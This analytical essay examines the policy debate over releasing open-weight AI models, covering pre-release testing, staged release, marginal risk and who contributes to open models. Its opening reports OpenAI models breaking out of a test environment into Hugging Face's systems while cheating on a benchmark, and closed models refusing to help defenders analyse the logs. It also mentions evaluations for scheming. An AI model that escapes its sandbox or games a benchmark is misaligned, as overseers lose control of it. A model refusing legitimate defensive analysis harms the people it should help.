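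Another reason to release weights, the signatories argue, is that defenders need models of comparable ability if attackers use advanced AI. They gained an example that same month when, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face asked commercial closed models to analyse the attack logs, but they refused on security grounds. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, which announces a coalition for open security tools, reports that Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

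The incident is good evidence that a defender may need a model that no supplier can switch off or restrict. A closed supplier could remove the obstacle by approving defenders in advance, but a company already under attack may not have time to apply. Hugging Face benefited from having GLM's weights, and this part of the safety case would hold even if Z.ai's employees had done all the work on the model.

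The third reason is the danger of relying on a few suppliers. Closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", the signatories write, and if everyone depends on a handful of them, each becomes a single point of failure. Government action can also cut off access to a closed model. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that in June the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, whereas nobody could have withdrawn a model that customers had already downloaded. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, put the point in political terms, asking whether superintelligence will be "centralized and restricted to a few institutions" or will empower everyone (Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026).

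The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that prohibition is the wrong response and ask instead for public spending on computing, datasets and evaluation, none of which would trace or reverse a modified model. NVIDIA goes slightly further in its announcement of the security coalition, acknowledging that people can remove a model's guardrails. It responds that closed models also get misused. That is true, but a developer that finds misuse on its own service can close the user's account.

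### Who signed, and what they sell

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) sorted the original signatories by business and found chip and server makers, cloud operators, software and security firms, and venture funds. None sold access to a closed frontier model. NVIDIA has the clearest interest in open weights because a hospital or regional cloud company that wants to run a downloaded model has to buy chips, whereas Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. Gee reports that NVIDIA has committed $26 billion to open-weight models, and compares this to Intel's move into motherboards in the 1990s, which made computers cheaper and so sold more processors. Replit, which builds its coding service on other companies' models, told Forlini that it would welcome price pressure from Chinese models.

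Commercial interest doesn't predict every signature. OpenAI and Google, which sell mostly closed models, joined within days, and Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by August 3. Forlini suspects that OpenAI was mainly worried about the government deciding which models companies may offer. Anthropic, which also sells closed models, did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought wide access was at least as likely to help attackers as defenders. Both sides have money at stake, so their arguments need checking on other grounds.

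Interests matter more for predicting who will keep releasing weights. Meta began releasing its Llama models in 2023, when it feared having to depend on another company's model, and withheld the weights of Muse Spark in April 2026, once it thought it could compete at the frontier. In August, Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta would resume releasing some models. Gee points out that the Chinese laboratories filled the gap in the meantime, and takes this as proof that open-weight AI doesn't need any particular company, but it still needs some company willing to pay for the training.

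### The factual claims behind the position

The case combines several claims about the world, and some could be true while others are false:

- People outside the laboratories make improvements that reach later base models, as well as variants for their own use.
- Open-weight laboratories catch up largely because they learn from one another's published work, more than by distilling closed models or buying more chips.
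- They put that work to use sooner than closed laboratories do.
- Enough money stays behind open releases, even when a company comes to think that it could earn more by keeping its best model closed.
- Outsiders find serious faults in open-weight models that the developer would have missed, and the corrections reach the people running copies.
- Defenders gain more than attackers from models that anyone can run and change, and could not get the same help through approved access to closed ones.
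- The safeguards that a developer gives up by releasing weights were doing little, either because attackers could get around them or because an equally capable free model already existed.

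## The case that release should wait for tests

Some people who value open weights think a developer should find out what a model can do in the wrong hands before publishing it. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells closed models, wants governments to require such tests. Thinking Machines, a startup that publishes the weights of its own models, runs the tests voluntarily and widens access in stages. Neither wants to ban open weights. Both start from the fact that a developer can't take back published weights, so a test can affect the decision to release only if it comes first.

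### Amodei's statement

On July 27, 2026, three days after the open letter appeared, Amodei replied on Anthropic's website. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", since they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Open weights hardly matter to this, because the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models themselves may have serious alignment problems, acting against their makers' intentions. Open weights may make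 these dangers worse. But legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers, so forbidding them to use Chinese models would do nothing to stop attacks.

Amodei also wants the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to deter industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier. Both proposals assume that Chinese progress depends on chips and distillation more than on any community of contributors. His third proposal is to require testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, could be exempt.

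He accepts that such testing would have to be global to work, and hopes China would cooperate at least on biological weapons, which threaten it too. Without China's cooperation, the proposal would miss most of the leading open-weight models, because they are Chinese and an American testing law wouldn't stop Chinese laboratories from releasing them.

### Why open weights raise the stakes of a test

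Amodei worries more about open weights because guardrails are hard to apply to them, nobody can easily monitor their use, and release is final. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point to a partial exception on monitoring. Some people run open-weight models through specialized hosting companies, which know which models their customers are running and could help watch for abuse, but a person planning an attack can avoid these companies.

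Supporters of open weights cite the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models against closed suppliers, but it also shows why a government might want the power to withdraw a model. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that the White House had flagged a security vulnerability, Anthropic disputed how serious it was, and the models then went offline for nearly three weeks under export controls. Whoever was right, the government could stop access while the two sides argued.

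Amodei's example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help somebody quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines. He wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions. But testing a model can only measure how much it helps an attacker. How fast a country can make and distribute a vaccine depends on factories, trials and hospitals, and somebody has to estimate that separately.

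Anthropic has money at stake in this debate. Axios reports that the company reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to defend its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal".

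That answers the charge about a ban but not the charge about the measures he supports. Tighter limits on chips and distillation would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors as well as the Chinese state, and any test that accounts for the removal of safeguards would be harder for open models to pass. But mandatory testing would also bind Anthropic, and at least one major open-weight developer, Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, accepts much of the reasoning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the safety organization Concordia AI, concludes that dangerous capabilities should trigger precautions at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a closed one, because the developer loses most of its means of limiting harm once the weights are released.

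### Staged release at Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines has a commercial reason to favour open weights. Fortune (2026) reports that its revenue comes from Tinker, a tool that customers such as the hedge fund Bridgewater use to fine-tune models, and good open models give them something to tune. Yet the company concluded in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published four days after Amodei's statement, that "releasing weights indiscriminately is not a safe path forward".

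Tests before release would assess both the model's safety and the world's readiness for it. Testers would check which harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people can get and use it, and what happens when somebody removes its guardrails. Readiness depends partly on whether organizations can patch their systems early or catch an attack in progress. A model that is too dangerous to publish today may therefore become safe enough later, without anyone changing it.

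Defenders need capable models to prepare with, but every additional user is a possible attacker. The company's solution is to widen access gradually. It might begin with monitored use on its own servers, offer fine-tuning there, or vet particular defenders. It would publish the weights only when the evidence supports it. Until then, it can watch for misuse and cut people off. But if the earlier steps take too long, defenders will be preparing for attacks by models that are already out of date.

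Thinking Machines followed this plan in November, when it offered a new model through Tinker with closed weights (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). Customers could fine-tune the model but could not yet download their versions. The company said it intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. A week may be enough to finish a test, but it gives defenders very little time to prepare. Announcing the date before the results were in also made it more awkward to act on a bad result.

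### How the company tested Inkling

The first Inkling, released on July 15, had 975 billion parameters and was well short of the frontier. Thinking Machines therefore mainly asked whether publishing it would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

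The company's own staff tested what Inkling knew about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and about hacking, and whether it could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. They also made openly harmful requests, observed how it behaved when it had tools, and gave it harmful prompts paired with similar harmless ones in 17 languages. Its results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

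Four outside organizations had early access to the model. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for example about suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to get the model to show dangerous weapons and hacking abilities. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage, and signs that the model could tell when it was being evaluated.

For the worst-case study, the company estimated what Inkling could do without its safeguards by fine-tuning variants to comply with requests instead of refusing them. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed.

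The scores in Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) make this plausible. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, Inkling scored 63.8% and the open-weight GLM 5.2 scored 82.7%. On a safety test using adversarial prompts, Inkling scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36%. Somebody looking for a more capable or more compliant model could already download one. But the card contains no scores for the weapons and hacking tests, so readers can't tell how far Inkling was from a dangerous level of ability.

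The company also reports that Inkling sometimes goes along with harmful requests framed as role-play, and it advises people who deploy the model to add their own filters. A business that wants to protect its customers may add them, but an attacker running a private copy will not.

Access became easier within about two weeks. The compressed version of Inkling needs four of NVIDIA's B300 chips. On July 30 Thinking Machines released Inkling-Small, whose compressed version needs one. The company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives the small model a score of 40 on a general capability index, against 41 for the large one. Comparing only these scores would miss that far more people can afford to run the small model.

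### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

When Thinking Machines asked what Inkling added to the models already available, it was assessing marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues define this as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Assessing marginal risk avoids the common mistake of showing that a model can give dangerous information without checking whether a search engine gives the same information.

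*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes Kapoor and colleagues' method in six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk without open models, and assesses how well existing defences cope with it. The analyst then gathers evidence of the marginal risk, meaning the risk that the weights add, estimates how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. For example, if criminals can already write convincing fraudulent emails, and spam filters work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the text, then a free model adds little risk. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to research on seven kinds of misuse, they found that most past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk.

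Their baseline is a world without open models, whereas Thinking Machines compared Inkling with other open-weight models. That comparison suits a company deciding about one release, because withholding Inkling would have left GLM 5.2 online. But it also means the baseline rises whenever anyone publishes a better open-weight model.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, show that how risky a release looks depends on what the model is compared with. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and other leading open-weight models did about as well. Compared with those models, gpt-oss added little. The comparison with human experts is much less reassuring, because the best models on the test scored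 within five points of OpenAI's estimate for experts.

### How ten small increases add up

Suppose, for illustration, that with existing tools the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack in any one year is 1%, and that developers may publish a model if it raises that chance by no more than a tenth of its current level. If developers release ten models in turn, each exactly at the limit, the first raises the chance to 1.1% and the tenth raises it from 2.36% to 2.59%. Each developer has truthfully reported a small increase, but the chance is now more than two and a half times what it was. An attacker needs only the tenth model, which is much more useful than anything available before the first.

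If a government had fixed the tolerable chance at 1.5% from the start, the fifth model would have failed, because it raises the chance to 1.61%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends setting a stable tolerable level of risk before assessing marginal risk, to avoid a "boiling frog" scenario in which small additions lead to an unacceptable total. Imprecise tests make this problem worse, because if a test can't detect differences smaller than a tenth, all ten developers may find no increase.

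Real baselines can move faster than this. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the November model scored 31 on a general index, 18 points more than Inkling-Small, which was 14 weeks older. The index measures usefulness rather than danger, so the risk may not have risen in proportion. The new model still trailed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on several coding tests, so a comparison with other open-weight models could again find that it added little.

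A developer could fairly reply that, with the ninth model already public, withholding the tenth avoids an increase of less than a quarter of a percentage point and loses the developer's users to whoever publishes next. A fixed limit works only if it binds all the developers who could cross it, which is a good argument for Amodei's preference for mandatory and global tests over voluntary ones. But Amodei's statement doesn't give a level of risk at which a model should fail. If regulators used the latest open-weight models as their baseline, mandatory testing would let the total rise in the same way.

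### Defenders also adapt between releases

The example so far assumes that nobody responds to the growing danger. In practice companies fix software, banks change their checks and governments stockpile medicines. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that improvements like these could keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable. Suppose that a round of defensive work follows each release and reduces the chance of a successful attack by a fixed percentage:

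| Reduction from each round of defensive work | After 1 release | After 5 releases | After 10 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10% | 1.61% | 2.59% |
| 4% | 1.06% | 1.31% | 1.72% |
| 8% | 1.01% | 1.06% | 1.13% |

If each round achieves an 8% reduction, ten releases leave the chance well below the 1.5% limit. But if models come out twice as fast, so that defenders complete only one round for every two releases, the same ten releases bring the chance to 1.71%. The reply therefore depends on how quickly defenders work compared with how quickly developers publish. Amodei worries that the top row may describe biology for years at a time.

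Tse and colleagues include society's resilience among the factors that should determine how much dangerous capability is acceptable, and Thinking Machines similarly considers whether the world is ready. Relying on defences that don't exist yet is risky. If a promised vaccine programme loses its funding, a developer can restrict a closed model again but can't recall weights it has already released.

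### What a test at release can cover

Amodei's measures make most sense if companies with many chips produce nearly all the dangerous capability, and outsiders mainly use it or remove the guardrails. Testing the developer's own model with its refusals removed would then catch most of the danger. Thinking Machines expects outsiders to contribute more. Willison, a programmer who writes about new models, describes Inkling as a base for people to fine-tune, and Thinking Machines argues that knowledge of what AI should do "lives with the people doing the work". Benkler similarly argues that people know which tasks suit them. This reasoning presumably applies to harmful work too, since a skilled hacker may know better than a safety tester what a model needs to learn about hacking.

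Training a model to stop refusing shows what it can already do, but not how much more capable further training could make it. OpenAI tried to measure the effect of further training before releasing gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They used tasks related to creating threats, with web access, for biology, and contests that require breaking into a system for hacking. The resulting versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger threshold. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method but not whether releasing the weights was wise.

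This is a much better guide to what later contributors could do, though the best outsider may achieve more than a single team does. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for the allocation gain, a team two standard deviations better than the average outsider only matches the best of about 27 outsiders, and a team three standard deviations better matches the best of about 440. The number of serious attempts may be small, because few people will try to make a model dangerous and fewer will have hardware comparable to OpenAI's, but it is likely to grow as hardware gets cheaper.

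Contributors can also use things that didn't exist when the model was tested, such as better tools for running agents or training data from a stronger model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other open models, in Inkling's final phase of training. No pre-release test of Kimi could have measured Inkling's capabilities. Inkling was itself tested, but a derivative that somebody uploads from home usually won't be. Amodei doesn't say whether a sufficiently capable derivative would need testing.

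Developers could allow for this by leaving a margin. If they expect outsiders to add ten points to a model's score on a hacking test within a year, they could publish only models that score at least ten points below the limit. They might also make dangerous abilities harder to add, by filtering the pretraining data or through the modular training methods that Amodei considers promising. They could also retest old models whenever better fine-tuning methods appear. They could not withdraw the weights after a bad result, but they could warn defenders and use the result to set the margin for the next release.

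## Who contributes to open-weight models

How much a developer should allow for later changes to a model depends on what outsiders do with it. Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face and from GitHub, where programmers write software together. Both sites keep each project in a repository, a folder with a record of every change (a "commit") and who made it, so researchers can count contributions on both in much the same way.

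### Few outsiders change a published model

*From OSS to Open Source AI*, by Hengzhi Ye and Minghui Zhou of Peking University, is the largest such comparison. It covers 1,440,527 model repositories from Hugging Face and a sample of 1,428,792 of the roughly 437 million software repositories on GitHub. After removing automated accounts, Ye and Zhou counted commits, discussion threads (which GitHub calls issues), and the stars or likes users give to show approval.

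| Per repository | GitHub, mean | Hugging Face, mean | GitHub, median | Hugging Face, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 1,464 | 10.7 | 24 | 2 |
| Discussion threads | 35.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stars or likes | 142.8 | 0.9 | 16 | 0 |

The median software repository on GitHub has 12 times as many commits as the median model repository. Ye and Zhou describe the gap as more than 100-fold, which is true of the means, but a few very large projects raise the GitHub mean. The largest has 71.9 million commits and by itself adds about 50 to the mean.

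They also checked who had committed to model repositories owned by organizations. Of the committers, 79.55% were members of the publishing organization, 19.36% were Hugging Face staff, and 1.09% were everyone else. For contrast, they cite a 2018 study by Dias, Steinmacher and Pinto of company-owned software, in which outsiders wrote 56.7% of the commits.

Outsiders do discuss models, and only 9% of the people in the discussion threads belonged to the publishing organization. Ye and Zhou had a language model sort the messages by topic and checked a hundred of them by hand. On GitHub, 42.7% of messages reported bugs and 28.2% suggested improvements. On Hugging Face, 40.0% asked for help with using the model and 22.3% shared test results or impressions. One user reported that a version of Llama 3.1 did better with a plain block of text than with the recommended chat format. A tip like this helps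 other users but doesn't change the model itself. Ye and Zhou call the GitHub pattern "collaborative improvement", in which users help improve a shared product, and the Hugging Face pattern "adaptive utilization", in which users adapt a copy for themselves.

Ye and Zhou then asked ten people with experience of both kinds of project to explain the difference. Several said that nobody can review a change to a model properly, because a new version is just a huge file of slightly different numbers. "If your changes are not traceable, how can you talk about co-working?" one asked. Others mentioned the cost of chips, private training data, commercial rivalry and the difficulty of repeating a training run exactly. These explanations fit Benkler's conditions well. The interviewees also agreed with the statistics, but this is weaker evidence because Ye and Zhou had shown them the results before asking.

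### What the comparison leaves out

The 1.09% figure is a share of people and the 56.7% figure is a share of commits, so they aren't directly comparable. If 99 employees made one commit each to a project and a single outsider made 130, outsiders would be 1% of its committers but would have written 57% of its commits. Real projects are rarely so lopsided, and outsiders almost certainly do more in company-owned software than in company-owned models, but the two percentages can't show how much more.

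The samples may not match either. Ye and Zhou included every Hugging Face model repository they could reach, a great many of them with no likes, while half of their GitHub repositories had at least 16 stars. They may therefore have compared fairly popular software with models of any popularity. Their figures for the 10,000 most popular repositories on each site partly address this concern. These repositories averaged about 2,360 commits on GitHub and 21 on Hugging Face, which is still a more than 100-fold difference.

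A commit can also represent very different amounts of work. Correcting a spelling mistake takes one commit, and so does uploading weights after a month of training.

The most serious problem for the question of peer production is that improvements to a model often appear outside the original project. Someone who improves Qwen's Polish normally uploads the result as a new model, which Ye and Zhou's method counts as a separate project with one contributor. vLLM, a program for running models efficiently, is a GitHub project, so its contributors count on the software side of the comparison. Ye and Zhou have good evidence that outsiders rarely edit a published model together, but their counts are much weaker evidence about whether people build on one another's work.

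People may also keep working together while moving from one repository to another. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) studied 1.12 million models and found that only 8.5% had received any comment or proposed change. Activity lasted about six weeks on average and faded fastest around the models that had attracted the most people. But people who run models on Apple computers, for example, moved together from each new release to the next, forming what the researchers call a nomadic community. Such a group can retain what it learns about running models after it loses interest in any one of them, and looking at a single repository would not reveal this.

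Outsiders mostly make small edits to a model's documentation, but Choksi and colleagues also found an exception. Geneformer, a model of gene activity maintained by a group of researchers, received substantial technical contributions. Its users were mostly biologists who shared a research problem, and the maintainer answered their requests, so it worked more like an ordinary open-source project.

### Model families are broad and mostly shallow

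In his memo, Sernau expected outsiders to improve models step by step. If they did, long chains of fine-tunes, each built on the last, would be common. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, looked for such chains among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the parent model each uploader named. A few chains run to nearly 40 generations, but many families consist of one popular model with a large number of direct children.

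They recorded 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent. The parent was itself a fine-tune in 40,922 of these (about 21%), and the grandparent was too in 10,965 (about 6%). These percentages give a rough estimate of how often outsiders build on one another's work. The true share could be lower, because a laboratory's own chat version can count as a fine-tune of its base model, or higher, because many uploaders don't name a parent.

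IBM's Granite 3.1 has a typical mix of descendants. The family has 147 members over five generations. Of the base model's 18 direct children, 13 are compressed copies and 5 are fine-tunes. Only two, both fine-tunes, have children of their own. Laufer and colleagues also found that people across the site seldom build on compressed copies or on adapters, which are small add-ons like those LoRA produces.

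Merging could make up for short lines of descent by combining improvements from several branches, but Longpre and colleagues found that merged models fell from 3.8% of downloads in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025.

Benkler's theory also predicts variety, but the evidence for this is mixed. Judging by uploaders' labels, two fine-tunes of the same model resemble each other more than either resembles that model, so people tend to change a model in similar ways. Derivatives usually list fewer languages than the base model, and English is the one most often kept. Their documentation is on average about half as long as the parent model's, which makes it harder for others to build on them.

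### Downloads measure use more than invention

Hugging Face's spring report on open-source AI (2026) counts more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen alone, but about half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 of 1.88 million models accounted for 49.6% of downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Hugging Face attributes the same percentage to only 200 models, probably by mistake, since the researchers took the top 200 models for each week, which came to 2,875 models in total.

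A study by Longpre and colleagues found that companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the period up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of individuals with no listed affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. Hugging Face repeats these figures in its own report but describes the companies' share of downloads as industry's share of "overall development". Its report doesn't independently confirm the figures, because all four of its authors also worked on the study.

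An upload can contain a new capability or an old one in a more convenient form. In the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads of new models, at 16.4%. It mostly converts other developers' models so that they run easily on personal computers. DeepSeek, which trains its own models, had 9.6%. Another popular file, "Wan_2.1_ComfyUI_repackaged", is Alibaba's video generator reformatted for a particular program.

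Repackaging can let people run a model when they couldn't have run the original, which matters for misuse as well as ordinary use. But it adds no new abilities, so a rise in downloads of repackaged models is evidence only that more people can use what the laboratories have made.

Individuals sometimes make new models that many people want. adetailer, which one user uploaded, tied with Google's BERT as the most downloaded model of the whole period, at 2.9% each. It finds faces and hands in a generated picture so that an image program can redraw them. Hugging Face also ranks individuals fourth among the makers of new "trending" models, and concludes that making a competitive model on one's own is "more accessible than ever". But the trending list reflects attention, which a model can attract by being amusing or small.

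These figures mostly reflect models other than leading language models. Text generators accounted for only 20% of downloads in 2025, and half of all downloads were of models with no more than about 406 million parameters. Kimi K3 is roughly 7,000 times that size. An individual can make a good face detector on one graphics card, so individuals' share could have grown even if they contribute almost nothing to the next Kimi model.

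### Outsiders contribute more to data and tests

A count of models also misses anyone who contributes something other than a model. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 developers from 14 language-model projects, ranging from Meta's Llama to volunteer groups. The interviews also covered data, software, testing and computing. The researchers added several projects to their sample because these were community-driven, so the interviews are a good guide to where collaboration can happen, but not to how common it is.

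Data work attracts the most contributors. More than 3,000 people contributed to Aya, a project of Cohere's nonprofit arm that aimed to cover 101 languages. One of its organizers said that speakers of neglected languages were especially keen because they knew what it was like to be left out. In Poland, volunteers at the SpeakLeash Foundation gave more than 60,000 responses to a survey about toxic text. The foundation's small team does most of the training for its Bielik models because few people in the country have the expertise.

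Hugging Face reports a similar surge in robotics, where the number of public datasets grew from 1,145 in 2024 to 26,991 in 2025. People can, for example, separately record robots handling household objects and pool the recordings afterwards.

The Beijing research institute BAAI released Infinity Instruct, a dataset it had prepared for post-training its own models, and within three months other developers had used it to post-train more than 130 models. BAAI in turn depends on outsiders for testing, since it can't write a benchmark for every ability it wants to measure.

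Training software draws fewer outside contributors than Benkler's account of free software would suggest. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, publishes GPT-NeoX, a program for training large models, and says outside contributions are rare because they require so much expertise. Smaller contributions, such as bug reports, are easier. For example, developers at Ai2 found a fault in how the widely used PyTorch software shuffled numbers and reported it to the team responsible.

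Post-training was the least open stage that Linåker and colleagues examined. Most teams kept it internal, though Hugging Face let a few startups try an unfinished version of its SmolLM model and used their feedback.

Some outside work does reach later base models. Land and Bartolo found that text fragments a model has barely seen in training can make it fail in strange ways. Outsiders can check this explanation much more easily when the developer publishes the training text, as Ai2 does. An Ai2 developer said the finding led to work that improved its models. The case for openness depends on contributions like this, and some individuals have also invented methods that laboratories adopted. But the Ai2 example owes as much to open data as to open weights, and most open-weight developers don't publish their data.

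### Motives are mixed, but owners make most of the decisions

The people in these projects have the mixture of motives that Benkler expected. SCB 10X, the venture arm of a Thai bank, wanted a model that understood Thai culture. It also wanted a reputation, and one of its developers thought it could never get one from a private model that no outsider had tried. A developer at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS felt that taxpayers should get something back for 800,000 hours of chip time. A developer at the Chinese company Ant Group guessed that half of the country's open-source AI community were doctoral students who did little except sleep and work.

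Control is less widely shared. Meta and Hugging Face decide for themselves what goes into Llama and SmolLM. AI Singapore, which is based at a university, usually requires a written agreement before an outsider can contribute. EleutherAI keeps the final say over its two main programs, because thousands of people rely on them and a careless change could break their work. It is much less strict about other projects. If someone suggests one that its staff have no time for, it may invite that person to run it.

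EleutherAI's volunteer projects fit Benkler's definition of peer production fairly well. So did the BigScience workshop, in which more than 1,000 participants produced the BLOOM language model. Aya's organizers set the schedule, but contributors could take on leadership roles. Llama does not fit the definition, no matter how many people adapt it, because Meta owns and runs the project.

Individual fine-tuners are harder to classify. They choose their own tasks, often because they love the subject, and can publish without anyone's approval. But they usually work alone and manage what they produce themselves. Open-weight AI therefore includes peer production, mostly of data, tests and tools, around models that organizations train and control.

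### Who owns the chips and the data

In a 2024 *Nature* article, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that openness alone does little to disturb the concentration of power in AI. They accepted that people can inspect, reuse and extend an open model. But a few companies still own most of the computing power and data needed to make one, and those companies also benefit when outsiders build on their models and software, because the results fit easily into their own products.

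Much of the evidence above supports them. One of Ye and Zhou's interviewees said their company had invested more than $500 million in a year, 70% of it on computing, and that individuals couldn't take part at that level. Even publicly backed projects depend on the big companies' releases. AI Singapore trained the first of its SEA-LION models itself, then built later versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

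Contributors can have power without being able to train a frontier model. The SEA-LION team could compare Llama with Gemma, use both, and train them on languages that neither Meta nor Google had made a priority. It would have much less freedom as a customer of a closed service. Some projects have also used public supercomputers to train their own models, as BLOOM did in France and Bielik did in Poland.

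The leading companies also change over time. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads before late 2022 and had lost most of that share by 2025. However, Longpre and colleagues warn that concentration began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen took a larger share. New leaders are good for users who want a choice, but they are also companies with many chips, so Widder, Whittaker and West seem to be right about who can make the next base model.

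Owning the chips gives a company much less control over a model once it has released it. Meta made people apply for access to Llama 3 and refused some of them. The developer at Ant Group could not apply for a Llama licence at all because they were in mainland China. In the discussion threads that Choksi and colleagues read, users who had been refused access complained to one another, and others told them where to find re-uploaded copies of the weights.

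## What sets the pace of open-weight improvement

Companies own the chips and train the base models, but outsiders could still set the pace of improvement if the companies depend on their ideas. To judge whether they do, we first need to know how fast open-weight models improve. Researchers usually measure this as a lag, the number of months since a closed model first did as well.

### Measuring the lag

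Raschka measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. On an index that puts models from different years on one scale, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release. Any estimate of the lag therefore depends partly on how recently a leading open-weight model came out.

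The lags at release show no clear trend. Raschka gives 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. The lag on one popular index had been shrinking since summer 2024, and Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to it that reached zero around December 3, 2026. Dborin doubted the forecast because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months for the whole period. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi by 31 points on Raschka's index.

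Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of task a model can complete. It finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but what happened to Dborin's line is a good reason not to count on it.

Open models lag further behind closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, than on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Part of the apparent closeness on public benchmarks may come from companies training for them.

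The lag in hacking ability matters most for safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of this lag in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on attacks against simulated company networks, including a 32-step attack that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On these attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. It warns that it used fewer networks than short tasks, and that it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models.

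In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The tests were different, so this doesn't show that the gap had widened again since July. It may have widened, though, because the open models AISI tested matched closed ones from February or earlier, and two closed models released in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI has seen.

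All these methods date a closed model from its release. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Suppose a closed laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open laboratory finishes and releases an equally capable model in July. The measured lag is three months, but the open laboratory is six months behind in research. Lambert thinks this difference in release delay is probably the largest reason that Chinese laboratories seem to keep up.

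### A steady lag fits every explanation

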